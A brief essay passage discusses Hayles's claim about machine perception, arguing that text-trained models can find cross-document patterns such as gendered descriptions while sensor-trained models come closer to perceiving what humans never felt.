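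Hayles's claim holds up better for patterns across many texts. A model trained on billions of documents, more than any person could read, can pick up a regularity in how they describe men and women that none of the writers noticed. The breadth of this view is new, even though every document came from within the human umwelt. A model trained on readings from wearable devices comes closer to what Hayles has in mind, because a sensor can record a change in heart rate that the wearer never felt or wrote about.
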